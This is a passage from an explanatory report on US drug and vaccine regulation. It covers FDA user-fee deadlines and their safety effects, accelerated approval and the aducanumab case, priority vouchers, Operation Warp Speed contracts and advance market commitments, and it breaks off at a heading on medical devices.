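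The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives a current median of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. These medians match the present deadlines because the clock for novel drugs now starts two months after the application arrives. The drug lag of the 1970s has also reversed. According to the Chamber, which lobbies for business, other countries were first to approve 70% of new medicines in 1992, but the United States is now first to approve about 70%.

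Hiring more reviewers probably explains much of the increase in speed. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In Carpenter and colleagues' statistical model, an extra hundred employees raised a pending drug's chance of approval in any given month by about a tenth. Congress could have paid for the same staff with tax money, but it used industry fees, which covered about half of what the FDA spent on drug reviews in 2008 and now cover about two thirds of its spending on human drugs. The fee system also requires the agency to negotiate its working methods every five years with the industry it regulates.

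Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated what patients and companies gained from the faster reviews. They used sales figures to value earlier access to each drug and found a total gain of $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They compared this with the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the fee system and companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Even if the system had caused all those withdrawals and the drugs had helped nobody, patients would have lost about 56,000 years of life.

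The estimate of years of life gained was converted from dollars, at $100,000 a year, rather than counted from patients who lived longer. It has the same weakness as Peltzman's estimate for the 1962 law, because it infers a drug's value from what people paid for it. The estimate of harm also leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. Still, the estimated gain is much larger than the estimated harm, and reviewing the same evidence faster seems to have done more good than harm.

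### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

Deadlines could cause harm that a larger staff alone would not, if officials rush to finish reviews in the last weeks. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), which compared drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline with those it approved at other times. After the agency found mistakes in the data, the researchers published a correction that summer. In the corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. A severe problem meant a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning. If the deadlines caused the whole difference, they led to about nine more drugs with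 severe safety problems in thirteen years.

The 2012 study used a longer record, of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, and found that the deadlines strongly affected when decisions were made. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chance of approval was about a twelfth of the sixth-month level. Approvals showed no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, their approval peak moved with it.

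Among the 337 drugs in the safety analysis, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The withdrawal figure is imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that officials had too little time at the end of the review to settle what the label should say and how doctors should manage the risks.

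Rushing is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the cases, though the study could not rule out every difference between the drugs. If hard cases took longer, drugs with awkward safety data would cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed. But the hardest cases should then have overrun the deadline, and the study counted drugs that overran in the comparison group. Carpenter and colleagues also found similar results when they compared last-minute drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same point in a review before 1992.

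Deadlines can cause some bad approvals and still do more good than harm, so none of this contradicts Philipson and colleagues. But it does suggest a cheap improvement, which is to allow an official with an unanswered safety question another month. By the worked example's figures, the extra month would add about $15 million to the cost of an approved drug.

### The renewal due by September 2027

The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA and the industry have negotiated terms for 2028 to 2032. The FDA must send the terms to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The draft terms would let the agency extend a deadline once if a factory inspection finds problems that the company is fixing. They would also give priority to companies' questions about the design of pivotal trials.

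The hardest argument in the PDUFA VIII negotiations was about where companies run their trials. In March, Gingery reported in *PDUFA VIII Negotiators Reach ‘Impasse’ On America First Proposal* (2026) that the two sides could not agree on the administration's plan. The notice the FDA published in August includes fee incentives for trials in the United States, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The fees, introduced to pay for reviewers, would then also serve industrial policy, although a well-run trial abroad shows as much about a drug as one in the United States.

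### How much proof is enough

Deadlines change how fast officials read the evidence but leave open how much they should demand. One way to decide is to compare the regulator's two possible errors. Let p be the chance that a drug works, B the net benefit to patients if it does, and H the harm to them if it doesn't. Approval does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as p > H / (B + H).

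Suppose a drug for a fatal disease would save 1,000 lives a year if it works, and would kill 100 people a year through side effects if it doesn't. The regulator should approve it if p, the probability that it works, is above 100/1,100, or 9%. If the disease were milder, so that a working drug did good equal to saving only 70 lives a year, and the side effects were the same, p would have to be above 100/170, or 59%.

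A regulator can use a trial's result to estimate how likely the drug is to work. By convention, a useless drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing, and a common design gives a working drug an 80% chance. If half of 1,000 drugs work, about 400 working drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones will pass, so a drug that passes is 97% likely to work. About 100 working drugs and 488 useless ones will fail, so a drug that fails still has a 17% chance of working. That is far too low for approval in the milder disease. But it is above the 9% threshold for the fatal one, so a regulator who followed the formula would approve that drug even after a failed trial.

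That conclusion depends on half of the tested drugs working. If only one in ten works, a drug that fails its trial has a 2% chance of working, and the regulator should refuse it even for the fatal disease. A lenient standard can itself lower these odds, because companies would submit more of their weak candidates.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which trial would do the least expected harm for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They counted the harm to patients who take a useless drug, the harm to patients who miss a good one, and the delay that a larger trial causes. For pancreatic cancer, the least harmful trial would have a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing a useless drug, roughly ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, the chance would be 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

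*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier draft by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), shows where the difference comes from. It rates harm from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of a useless drug 0.07. The table gives some of the draft's results. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of passing a drug that works would need 1,345 patients in each group.

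| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

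The table as a whole does not support relaxing the approval standard across the board, although critics of the FDA can cite the pancreatic cancer result. The best standard was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, but for nine of those 20 it was still under 5%. For 22 diseases the best trial was larger than the conventional one, because missing a good drug for a common or deadly disease does so much harm that the trial should almost never miss one.

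The model also assumes that half of all candidates work and that side effects are equally bad for every disease, and it leaves out money. At the draft's standard for pancreatic cancer, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked, the figure would be 72%, and patients and insurers would pay for the useless drugs. The exact percentages are a poor basis for policy. The argument for varying the standard with the severity of the disease is stronger, and AIDS patients had already made it in the 1980s.

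### AIDS and approval on a surrogate endpoint

In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to AIDS drugs. Most people with AIDS could then expect to die within a few years, so a trial that waited to count deaths would finish too late for them. In 1991 the FDA approved didanosine, an AIDS drug, mainly because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In 1992 the agency turned this exception into a general rule called accelerated approval.

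Under the 1992 accelerated approval rule, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease on a surrogate endpoint, such as a cell count, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

AIDS research soon showed the risk of relying on a surrogate. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms started zidovudine, the first AIDS drug, either immediately or later. Those treated early had higher CD4 counts throughout, but after about three years they were no more likely to be alive. A few years later, doctors began to measure the amount of virus in the blood, which proved a far better guide. In 1996 the FDA took 42 days to approve indinavir, one of a new class of drugs that sharply reduced the amount of virus. AIDS deaths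 in the United States fell by nearly half the next year as doctors combined the new drugs with older ones, and thousands more people would have died if the FDA had waited for survival data.

### Confirmatory trials that finish late or fail

Accelerated approval works as intended only if someone finishes the second trial. The maker has little reason to hurry once the drug is on sale, as with other studies that companies promise at approval. Patients are also reluctant to join a trial in which they might get a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

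The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 still lacked a completed confirmatory trial. About a third of those trials were past their planned completion dates. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

Many trials that do finish fail to show a benefit that patients would notice. In 2024 Kesselheim and two colleagues examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, at least nine of them without that proof, usually because the drug had again improved a surrogate endpoint. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still waiting. Some drugs not proven to lengthen life may still do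 so, since patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug later, but doctors and patients can't tell which ones.

Withdrawing a drug can take years even after its confirmatory trial fails. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial in about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found no benefit. The company contested the withdrawal, and the FDA did not complete it until April 2023.

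### Aducanumab

The best-known dispute over accelerated approval concerned aducanumab, an antibody that the company Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Many researchers believe amyloid helps cause the disease, but earlier drugs that targeted amyloid had not slowed patients' decline.

Biogen ran two pivotal trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Seven months later it announced that, with more data, one had succeeded. The table shows how far patients declined over about 18 months on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

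| Trial | Patients | Decline on placebo | Decline on high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | 1,638 | 1.74 points | 1.35 points |
| ENGAGE | 1,647 | 1.56 points | 1.59 points |

In EMERGE the drug slowed decline by 22%, or 0.39 points, but many doctors doubted that patients or their families would notice the difference. In ENGAGE it did not slow decline. Scans found swelling or bleeding in the brains of about 40% of patients on the high dose, mostly without symptoms. Biogen argued that the trials' results differed because more patients in EMERGE had received the full dose for long enough. This was plausible, but the company came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and only a new trial could have tested it.

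In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, given the other results. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the agency nevertheless granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, a surrogate endpoint that it had not asked the advisers to consider. Three advisers resigned. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial.

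Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Most people with Alzheimer's disease are over 65, so Medicare would pay for most of the treatment. Treating a million patients would have cost $56 billion a year, more than Medicare then spent on all the drugs that doctors administer in clinics. Medicare raised its monthly premium for 2022 partly to prepare for the expense, and Biogen halved the price.

In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in approved randomised trials. It would cover similar drugs more widely if they won full approval on evidence of a real benefit. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug and does not consider its price. Medicare decides whether treatment is "reasonable and necessary", and it usually accepts the FDA's judgement. This time it required more evidence than the FDA had, and few patients could afford the drug without coverage. Aducanumab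 had brought in only about $3 million in 2021, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and stop the confirmatory trial.

Patients' groups complained that Medicare had overruled the agency with the scientific expertise, and that the decision would deter research on Alzheimer's disease. The next drug of the same kind, lecanemab, gives some evidence against the worry about research. In September 2022, Eisai and Biogen announced that it had slowed decline by 27% in a trial of 1,795 patients. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023 because it removed amyloid, and full approval that July based on the trial. Medicare then began to cover it more widely, on condition that doctors reported their patients' results. Medicare's rule didn't cause the trial, which had started in 2019, but it made the result worth far more to the companies because full approval now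 brought wider coverage.

A payer can strengthen a weak approval rule in this way only if it buys for a large share of patients and the law lets it refuse to cover a drug. Medicaid must cover almost every approved drug whose maker gives it the required discounts.

Congress tightened the rule in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, while the company still has a strong reason to recruit patients quickly. Companies must report the trial's progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. The law leaves the choice of surrogate endpoint to the FDA, so it would not have prevented the approval of aducanumab.

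### One pivotal trial instead of two

For decades the FDA usually asked for two successful pivotal trials. A 1997 law let it accept one trial with supporting evidence, and by the 2020s it often did, especially for cancer and rare diseases. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and biological products, announced in a medical journal that one trial would become the default.

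A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual standard, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Suppose a working drug passes each trial 90% of the time. If half of all candidates work, a drug that passes one trial is 97% likely to work, and a second trial raises that only to 99.9%. If one candidate in ten works, a drug that passes one trial is 80% likely to work, and one that passes two is 99% likely to work. Requiring two trials also means rejecting more working drugs, 19% instead of 10%. A second trial is expensive, and dropping it makes the most sense when the science behind a drug is well established.

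The arithmetic assumes that chance is the only reason a trial misleads. A trial may also mislead because its patients are unusual or its method is faulty, and making it larger wouldn't fix either problem. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, aducanumab would have looked like a modest success.

For some diseases even one ordinary trial is impossible. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disorder using a gene-editing drug designed for his mutation. No other patient may ever need that drug. In November 2025 Makary and Prasad proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such therapies. The FDA would look for a known genetic cause, proof that the treatment had corrected it, and improvement in a few successive patients compared with the usual course of the disease. A company could then adapt the method to other mutations without starting again, but would have to keep collecting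 data after approval.

The case for this is strong when untreated patients get steadily worse, because any improvement is then hard to explain otherwise. It is weaker for diseases whose symptoms come and go. The pathway also leaves open how a developer recovers its costs when each version has one customer.

### Priority vouchers and political pressure

In June 2025 Makary launched "national priority vouchers" to cut the review of selected drugs from ten to twelve months to one or two. A company with a voucher could submit its application in parts and talk to the FDA more often, and a council of senior officials reviewed the result. Each voucher applied to one product, and the company could not transfer it, unlike the FDA's older review vouchers (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

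By early 2026 the agency had approved four products, each within two months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). One was a drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that had cut deaths by 54% in a phase 3 trial. The first approval, in December 2025, was for Augmentin XR, an antibiotic that the FDA had already approved in 2002. Neither was a hard test of whether officials can judge an unfamiliar drug in eight weeks. If the findings about deadlines apply, the extra safety problems would appear only after several years of use.

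The way the FDA chose the drugs caused more concern than the speed of review. The commissioner's office chose them based on national priorities that included affordability and manufacturing in the United States as well as medical need. Ten months of extra sales under patent could be worth several hundred million dollars to the maker of a best-selling drug. A company could improve its chance of getting those months by cutting a price or building a factory, neither of which has anything to do with whether its drug works. The user-fee deadlines, by contrast, apply to every company on published terms.

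Senior officials also became involved in individual reviews. BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* reports that Sanofi asked the FDA to revoke the voucher for its diabetes drug Tzield after Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, interfered in the review. Her successor, Michael Davis, confirmed the interference in a memo in June 2026. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer work for two decades and briefly ran the drug centre, said in January that the firewall between political appointees and reviews had been breached (Sutter 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*). The agency also refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, then reversed that decision after President Trump reportedly spoke to Makary.

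These individual cases, several of them from critics or unnamed sources, do not show how often pressure changed a decision, but they matter to companies that must choose a trial design years before they apply. In 2025 the health department announced cuts of about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, though it said it would not cut drug reviewers. At least four people ran the drug centre between July 2025 and June 2026, and Makary and Prasad both left in the spring of 2026. BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* reports that the agency reversed advice given to rare-disease companies under earlier leaders, then changed some of it again after the two men left. A wasted trial does less harm to a large company than to a small one with a single drug.

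Makary had also announced several policies in journal articles instead of formal rules, which made them easy to undo. The agency has since retreated from some of them, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. By June 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 priority vouchers and approved seven drugs under them. It has awarded none since Makary left in May, though the health department says the pilot continues. Liu (2026) reported in November, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that the agency also appears to have stopped publishing the letters in which it refuses drugs. Those letters had given companies a rare chance to see what evidence the agency considered too weak in rivals' failed applications.

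## Covid-19 vaccines: governments pay before approval

Faster reviews and provisional evidence shorten the last stages of a drug's development. Most of the time saved on Covid-19 vaccines came earlier, because the US government paid companies to begin each stage before they had results from the previous one. The companies still had to run large controlled trials, and the FDA could still refuse the vaccines.

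The programme, Operation Warp Speed, began in May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defence departments. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. New vaccines typically take a decade or more to develop, but the FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than a year after scientists had read the virus's genetic code.

### Building the factory before the results

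Manheim and Foster (2021) explain in *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* that companies usually wait until a vaccine has proved safe and effective before preparing to mass-produce it. Waiting makes commercial sense, but during an epidemic the delay does great harm to everyone else.

Suppose an epidemic costs a country $500 million a day, and a candidate vaccine has one chance in four of working. A factory costs $2 billion and takes 180 days to build. A government that waits for the trial results will never waste a factory, but if the vaccine works, the country suffers 180 more days of the epidemic, at a cost of $90 billion. Building early avoids that loss a quarter of the time, which is worth $22.5 billion on average. It wastes the factory three quarters of the time, which costs $1.5 billion on average. The government should build early if

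p × D × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the vaccine works, D the days saved, L the loss per day and C the cost of the factory. With these numbers, it should build for any vaccine with more than about a 2% chance.

By contrast, a company that expects to make $1 billion from a successful vaccine won't risk $1.5 billion to get that money six months sooner, unless a rival would otherwise take its customers. At a 10.5% return, getting the money sooner is worth about $50 million, or $12.5 million after allowing for the chance of failure.

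The same reasoning favours backing several vaccines at once. If the government has built factories for five such candidates, there is still a 24% chance that all five will fail. Building a factory for a sixth raises the chance of at least one success by about six percentage points. That increase is worth $5.3 billion, and the factory costs $2 billion. This assumes that the candidates fail independently, so the government should choose ones that work in different ways.

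### From six candidates to two authorised vaccines

Warp Speed chose six candidates, two from each of three technologies, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. All six trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein on the surface of the virus. Moderna and Pfizer, with its German partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make the protein. No mRNA vaccine had ever been licensed. Janssen and AstraZeneca put the instructions inside a harmless virus, and Novavax and Sanofi injected the protein itself. Using three technologies protected the programme if one failed, but if the spike protein had been the wrong target, all six vaccines would probably have failed.

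The companies saved time by overlapping steps they normally take in sequence. Every company that had started a phase 3 trial by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1, though each first collected early safety and antibody results from a small number of people. One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing its data before moving to phase 3, instead of the usual six months. At least half began human trials before they had completed certain animal studies, relying partly on data from earlier vaccines made with the same technology. One did not take the time to find the lowest effective dose, so it may have used more vaccine per person than necessary when doses were scarce.

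The companies saved time despite running unusually large trials. Pfizer's phase 3 trial had about 43,500 participants and Moderna's about 30,400, compared with an average of 630 for phase 3 drug trials. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who received a placebo and 8 who received the vaccine fell ill with Covid-19. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). In Moderna's trial, the numbers were 185 and 11, an efficacy of 94%. The trials finished quickly partly because the virus was so common. If infections had been a tenth as frequent, trials of the same size would have needed about ten times as long to collect as many cases.

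The FDA reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Pfizer asked for authorisation on 20 November and received it three weeks later. Moderna received its authorisation on 18 December.

Both were emergency use authorisations, which allow people to use an unlicensed product during a declared emergency. The law requires only reason to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA demanded much more for vaccines that millions of healthy people would take, including clear and compelling results from at least one phase 3 trial. Unlike most accelerated approvals, these decisions were based on whether people fell ill rather than on a surrogate endpoint such as antibody levels. The FDA's main concession was to accept a median follow-up of two months after the second dose, instead of the six months or more that companies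 usually provide for a full licence.

Six months of follow-up would probably not have revealed the worst safety problem, a rare and severe type of blood clot caused by Janssen's vaccine. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in Janssen's main trial, and a side effect that strikes one person in a million has only about a 2% chance of appearing even once in a group that size. Doctors' reports revealed the problem less than seven weeks after the FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. Officials recommended a pause in its use on 13 April, after six cases among nearly seven million doses.

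Early payment did not prevent every manufacturing delay. By the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the number due by the end of March. Staff at one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

### Protection from lawsuits

Among a hundred million vaccinated people, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and some of those will blame the vaccine. A company might refuse to sell a vaccine if it had to defend itself against every claim. The PREP Act of 2005 lets the health secretary protect makers of emergency products from lawsuits, except over wilful misconduct, and the secretary did so for Covid-19 in March 2020. People who believe a vaccine injured them can apply to a federal fund, but it has rejected the great majority of the Covid-19 claims it has decided.

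This protection from liability removes one of the usual reasons for a company to be careful, the fear of paying damages. The trials and the FDA's power to reject a vaccine therefore matter more. If a government waived both liability and the requirement for proof, little except reputation would discourage a company from selling a harmful product.

### The Moderna and Pfizer contracts

GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) describes the very different contracts held by the two companies that finished first. The total for Moderna's development funding comes from a Congressional Research Service contract list (2020).

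| Terms | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| Development money | $955 million | none |
| First order | 100 million doses, August 2020 | 100 million doses, July 2020 |
| Price per dose | $12.25, plus $3 if authorised by the end of January 2021 | $19.50 |
| When the government paid | as the company met milestones, even without authorisation | on delivery, after authorisation |
| Officials inside the factories | yes | no |
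| Government may have another company make the vaccine if the developer stops | yes | no |

Moderna was a small company with no product on the market and could not have paid for a 30,000-person trial and a new supply chain by itself. Pfizer could, and it kept officials out of its plants by refusing development money. Its vaccine still had some public backing, because the German government had promised its partner BioNTech up to €375 million.

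Pfizer's higher price per dose looks like a charge for taking the risk of failure. The government later bought another 200 million doses from Moderna at $16.50 each. Including the development money, its first 300 million Moderna doses cost about $19.27 each, almost exactly what Pfizer charged for its first order. But the government would have lost much of its money if Moderna's vaccine had failed, and nothing if Pfizer's had.

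Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) argue in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that paying only for success can cost a government more than paying before approval, because the company knows more than the government about its chances. A company that spends $1 billion on a vaccine with an even chance of working must earn $2 billion when it succeeds to break even on average. If it can persuade the government that the chance is only 40%, it will get $2.5 billion.

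Castillo and colleagues also recommend paying for factory capacity instead of a number of doses. A company with an order for 100 million doses earns the same whether it fills the order in three months or twelve, and a smaller, slower factory is cheaper to build. Penalties for late delivery could fix this, but few companies would accept penalties that reflected the full harm of delay to the public.

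Between March and November 2020, the government agreed to pay the six companies an estimated $12.8 billion for development and a first 600 million doses. The government's commitments later reached about $29 billion across seven manufacturers, including $12 billion to Pfizer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Government’s Role in Domestic and Global COVID-19 Vaccine Supply*. AstraZeneca's and Sanofi's vaccines never received US authorisation, and Novavax's received it only in July 2022. By the logic of the worked example, if no vaccine in a programme fails, the programme has probably backed too few.

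### The pneumococcal vaccine scheme

Economists had proposed a more general version of these contracts years earlier. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to top up the price of any vaccine that meets a set standard, and a company that takes the money agrees to keep its price close to the cost of manufacture. Like the antibiotic subscriptions, this is a pull incentive, paid only for a successful product. It also addresses hold-up, in which a buyer bargains the price down once a company has built its factory, because the company would rather sell cheaply than leave the factory idle. A company that expects this builds a smaller factory or none.

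In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The program capped the price at $3.50 a dose for ten years. A company that promised to supply a given share of the expected need, 200 million doses a year, received the same share of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each initially committed to 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, and so each earned $225 million in subsidies.

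By 2016 the scheme was supplying more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who all helped design the scheme, report that the vaccines have saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many of the children would have received a vaccine without the scheme.

The scheme probably did little to bring about new vaccines, because suitable ones were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019, but it had also received substantial push funding. There is better evidence that the scheme sped up supply. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine's rollout with that of the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body bought for the same countries without an advance commitment.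 Pneumococcal coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

That comparison involves two vaccines that may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were to make. An outside assessment, *Unjournal Evals*, calls for further checks on the paper's estimates.

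Activists also complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that many people can die if companies refuse an offer because it is too low. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the companies would refuse $2. But both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90, so the donors could probably have paid at least one of them less.

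### What earlier supply was worth

Castillo and colleagues estimated the value of Covid-19 vaccine capacity in early 2021, assuming that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month in lost output, health and education. A vaccine course is all the doses one person needs.

| Courses the world can make per year | Benefit over two years | Months until 70% of the world is vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
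| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | 66.0 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | 33.7 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | 23.0 |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | 17.6 |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | 14.4 |

They took three billion courses a year as the capacity then in place, which gives an average benefit of about $5,800 per course of annual capacity. Companies were charging $6 to $40 a course. The average exaggerates the case for building more, because the first vaccines go to the people who need them most. Expanding from four billion to five billion courses a year adds about $900 per course of capacity, still more than twenty times the highest price. An extra billion courses of annual capacity would have been worth $989 billion if it had opened in April 2021 and $576 billion if it had opened in July.

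It is less certain how much of this governments caused. Alex Tabarrok, a co-author of the study, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that advance commitments were worth $2.4 trillion if they had raised capacity from two billion to three billion courses. He had lobbied for such commitments. His figure assumes that they caused the whole increase, but demand for a Covid-19 vaccine was obvious and companies would have built some of that capacity anyway.

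Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, estimated that developing and delivering the vaccines worldwide cost $79.4 billion, including $42.7 billion in advance purchases. They valued the benefits at between $6.4 trillion and $64.3 trillion. The higher figure is based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and the lower one on what it costs health systems to gain a year of healthy life in other ways. Preventing illnesses and deaths also saved $564 billion in economic output, about seven times the cost of the vaccines. But the study compares the vaccination campaign with a year without any vaccine, so it does not measure what the government contracts added.

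### Conditions that made the speed possible

Scientists knew which part of the virus to target because they had studied the spike proteins of related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. Developers have failed for forty years to make an HIV vaccine, and a larger purchase order in 2020 would not have produced one. Governments funded much of the early research behind the Covid-19 vaccines. The Pentagon's research agency, for example, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology. Benjamin and colleagues exclude pre-pandemic research from their costs.

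The source of the money was also unusual. Warp Speed relied largely on emergency funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021). COVAX, the international scheme that supplied poorer countries, also tried to invest in factories early, but it did not raise the $6.4 billion it needed for manufacturing by the end of 2020, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*.

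The vaccines were developed so quickly that disputes over who owned the technology were left for later, and these disputes did not keep the vaccines off the market during the emergency. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health disagreed over who had invented the central genetic sequence in Moderna's vaccine, and Moderna eventually paid the agency $400 million to license a related technique. In 2022 Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech for patent infringement, while other companies sued Moderna.

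The government obtained few rights over prices. Officials told GAO that competition among several vaccines would make price gouging unlikely. When American sales moved to the commercial market in 2023, Moderna and Pfizer set list prices of roughly $120 to $130 a dose, at least six times what the government had first paid. Smaller orders and single-dose packaging explain some of the increase.

### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

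The US government later withdrew much of its support for mRNA vaccine technology, which it had helped to prove. In May 2025 the health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled an award to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. In August it began winding down 22 other mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The same month, the FDA ended the remaining emergency authorisations for Covid-19 vaccines and approved that season's versions only for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at higher risk. To sell to healthy younger adults, a company would need to run new placebo-controlled trials. In early 2026 the FDA briefly refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine.

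Stéphane Bancel, Moderna's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, because it could not earn a return without the American market. But he had an interest in blaming the government, and Moderna's revenue had fallen from about $19 billion in 2022 to about $3 billion in 2024, before any of these decisions, as people stopped getting boosters. Falling sales would have forced cuts under any administration, so it is hard to say how much the policy changes reduced investment. Development of the bird flu vaccine continued because CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, agreed to pay up to $54 million towards its final trial.

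The reversal also affects which contracts a company would accept in the next pandemic. A purchase order like Pfizer's pays nothing unless the FDA authorises the product, so the company bears the risk that officials will change the standard halfway through. A company that fears this will want to be paid in stages, as Moderna was, and the public will then bear more of the cost if the product fails.

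## Medical devices: what happened when approval rules were relaxed

Medical devices allow the comparison that Peltzman could not make for the 1962 drug law. The FDA sorts devices into types, such as soft contact lenses or hospital beds, and it has moved some types to lighter rules while leaving similar ones under the existing rules. After these moves, companies brought out more devices and more new firms entered the market. The effect on patient harm is harder to establish and seems to differ between riskier and simpler devices.

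### Approval and clearance

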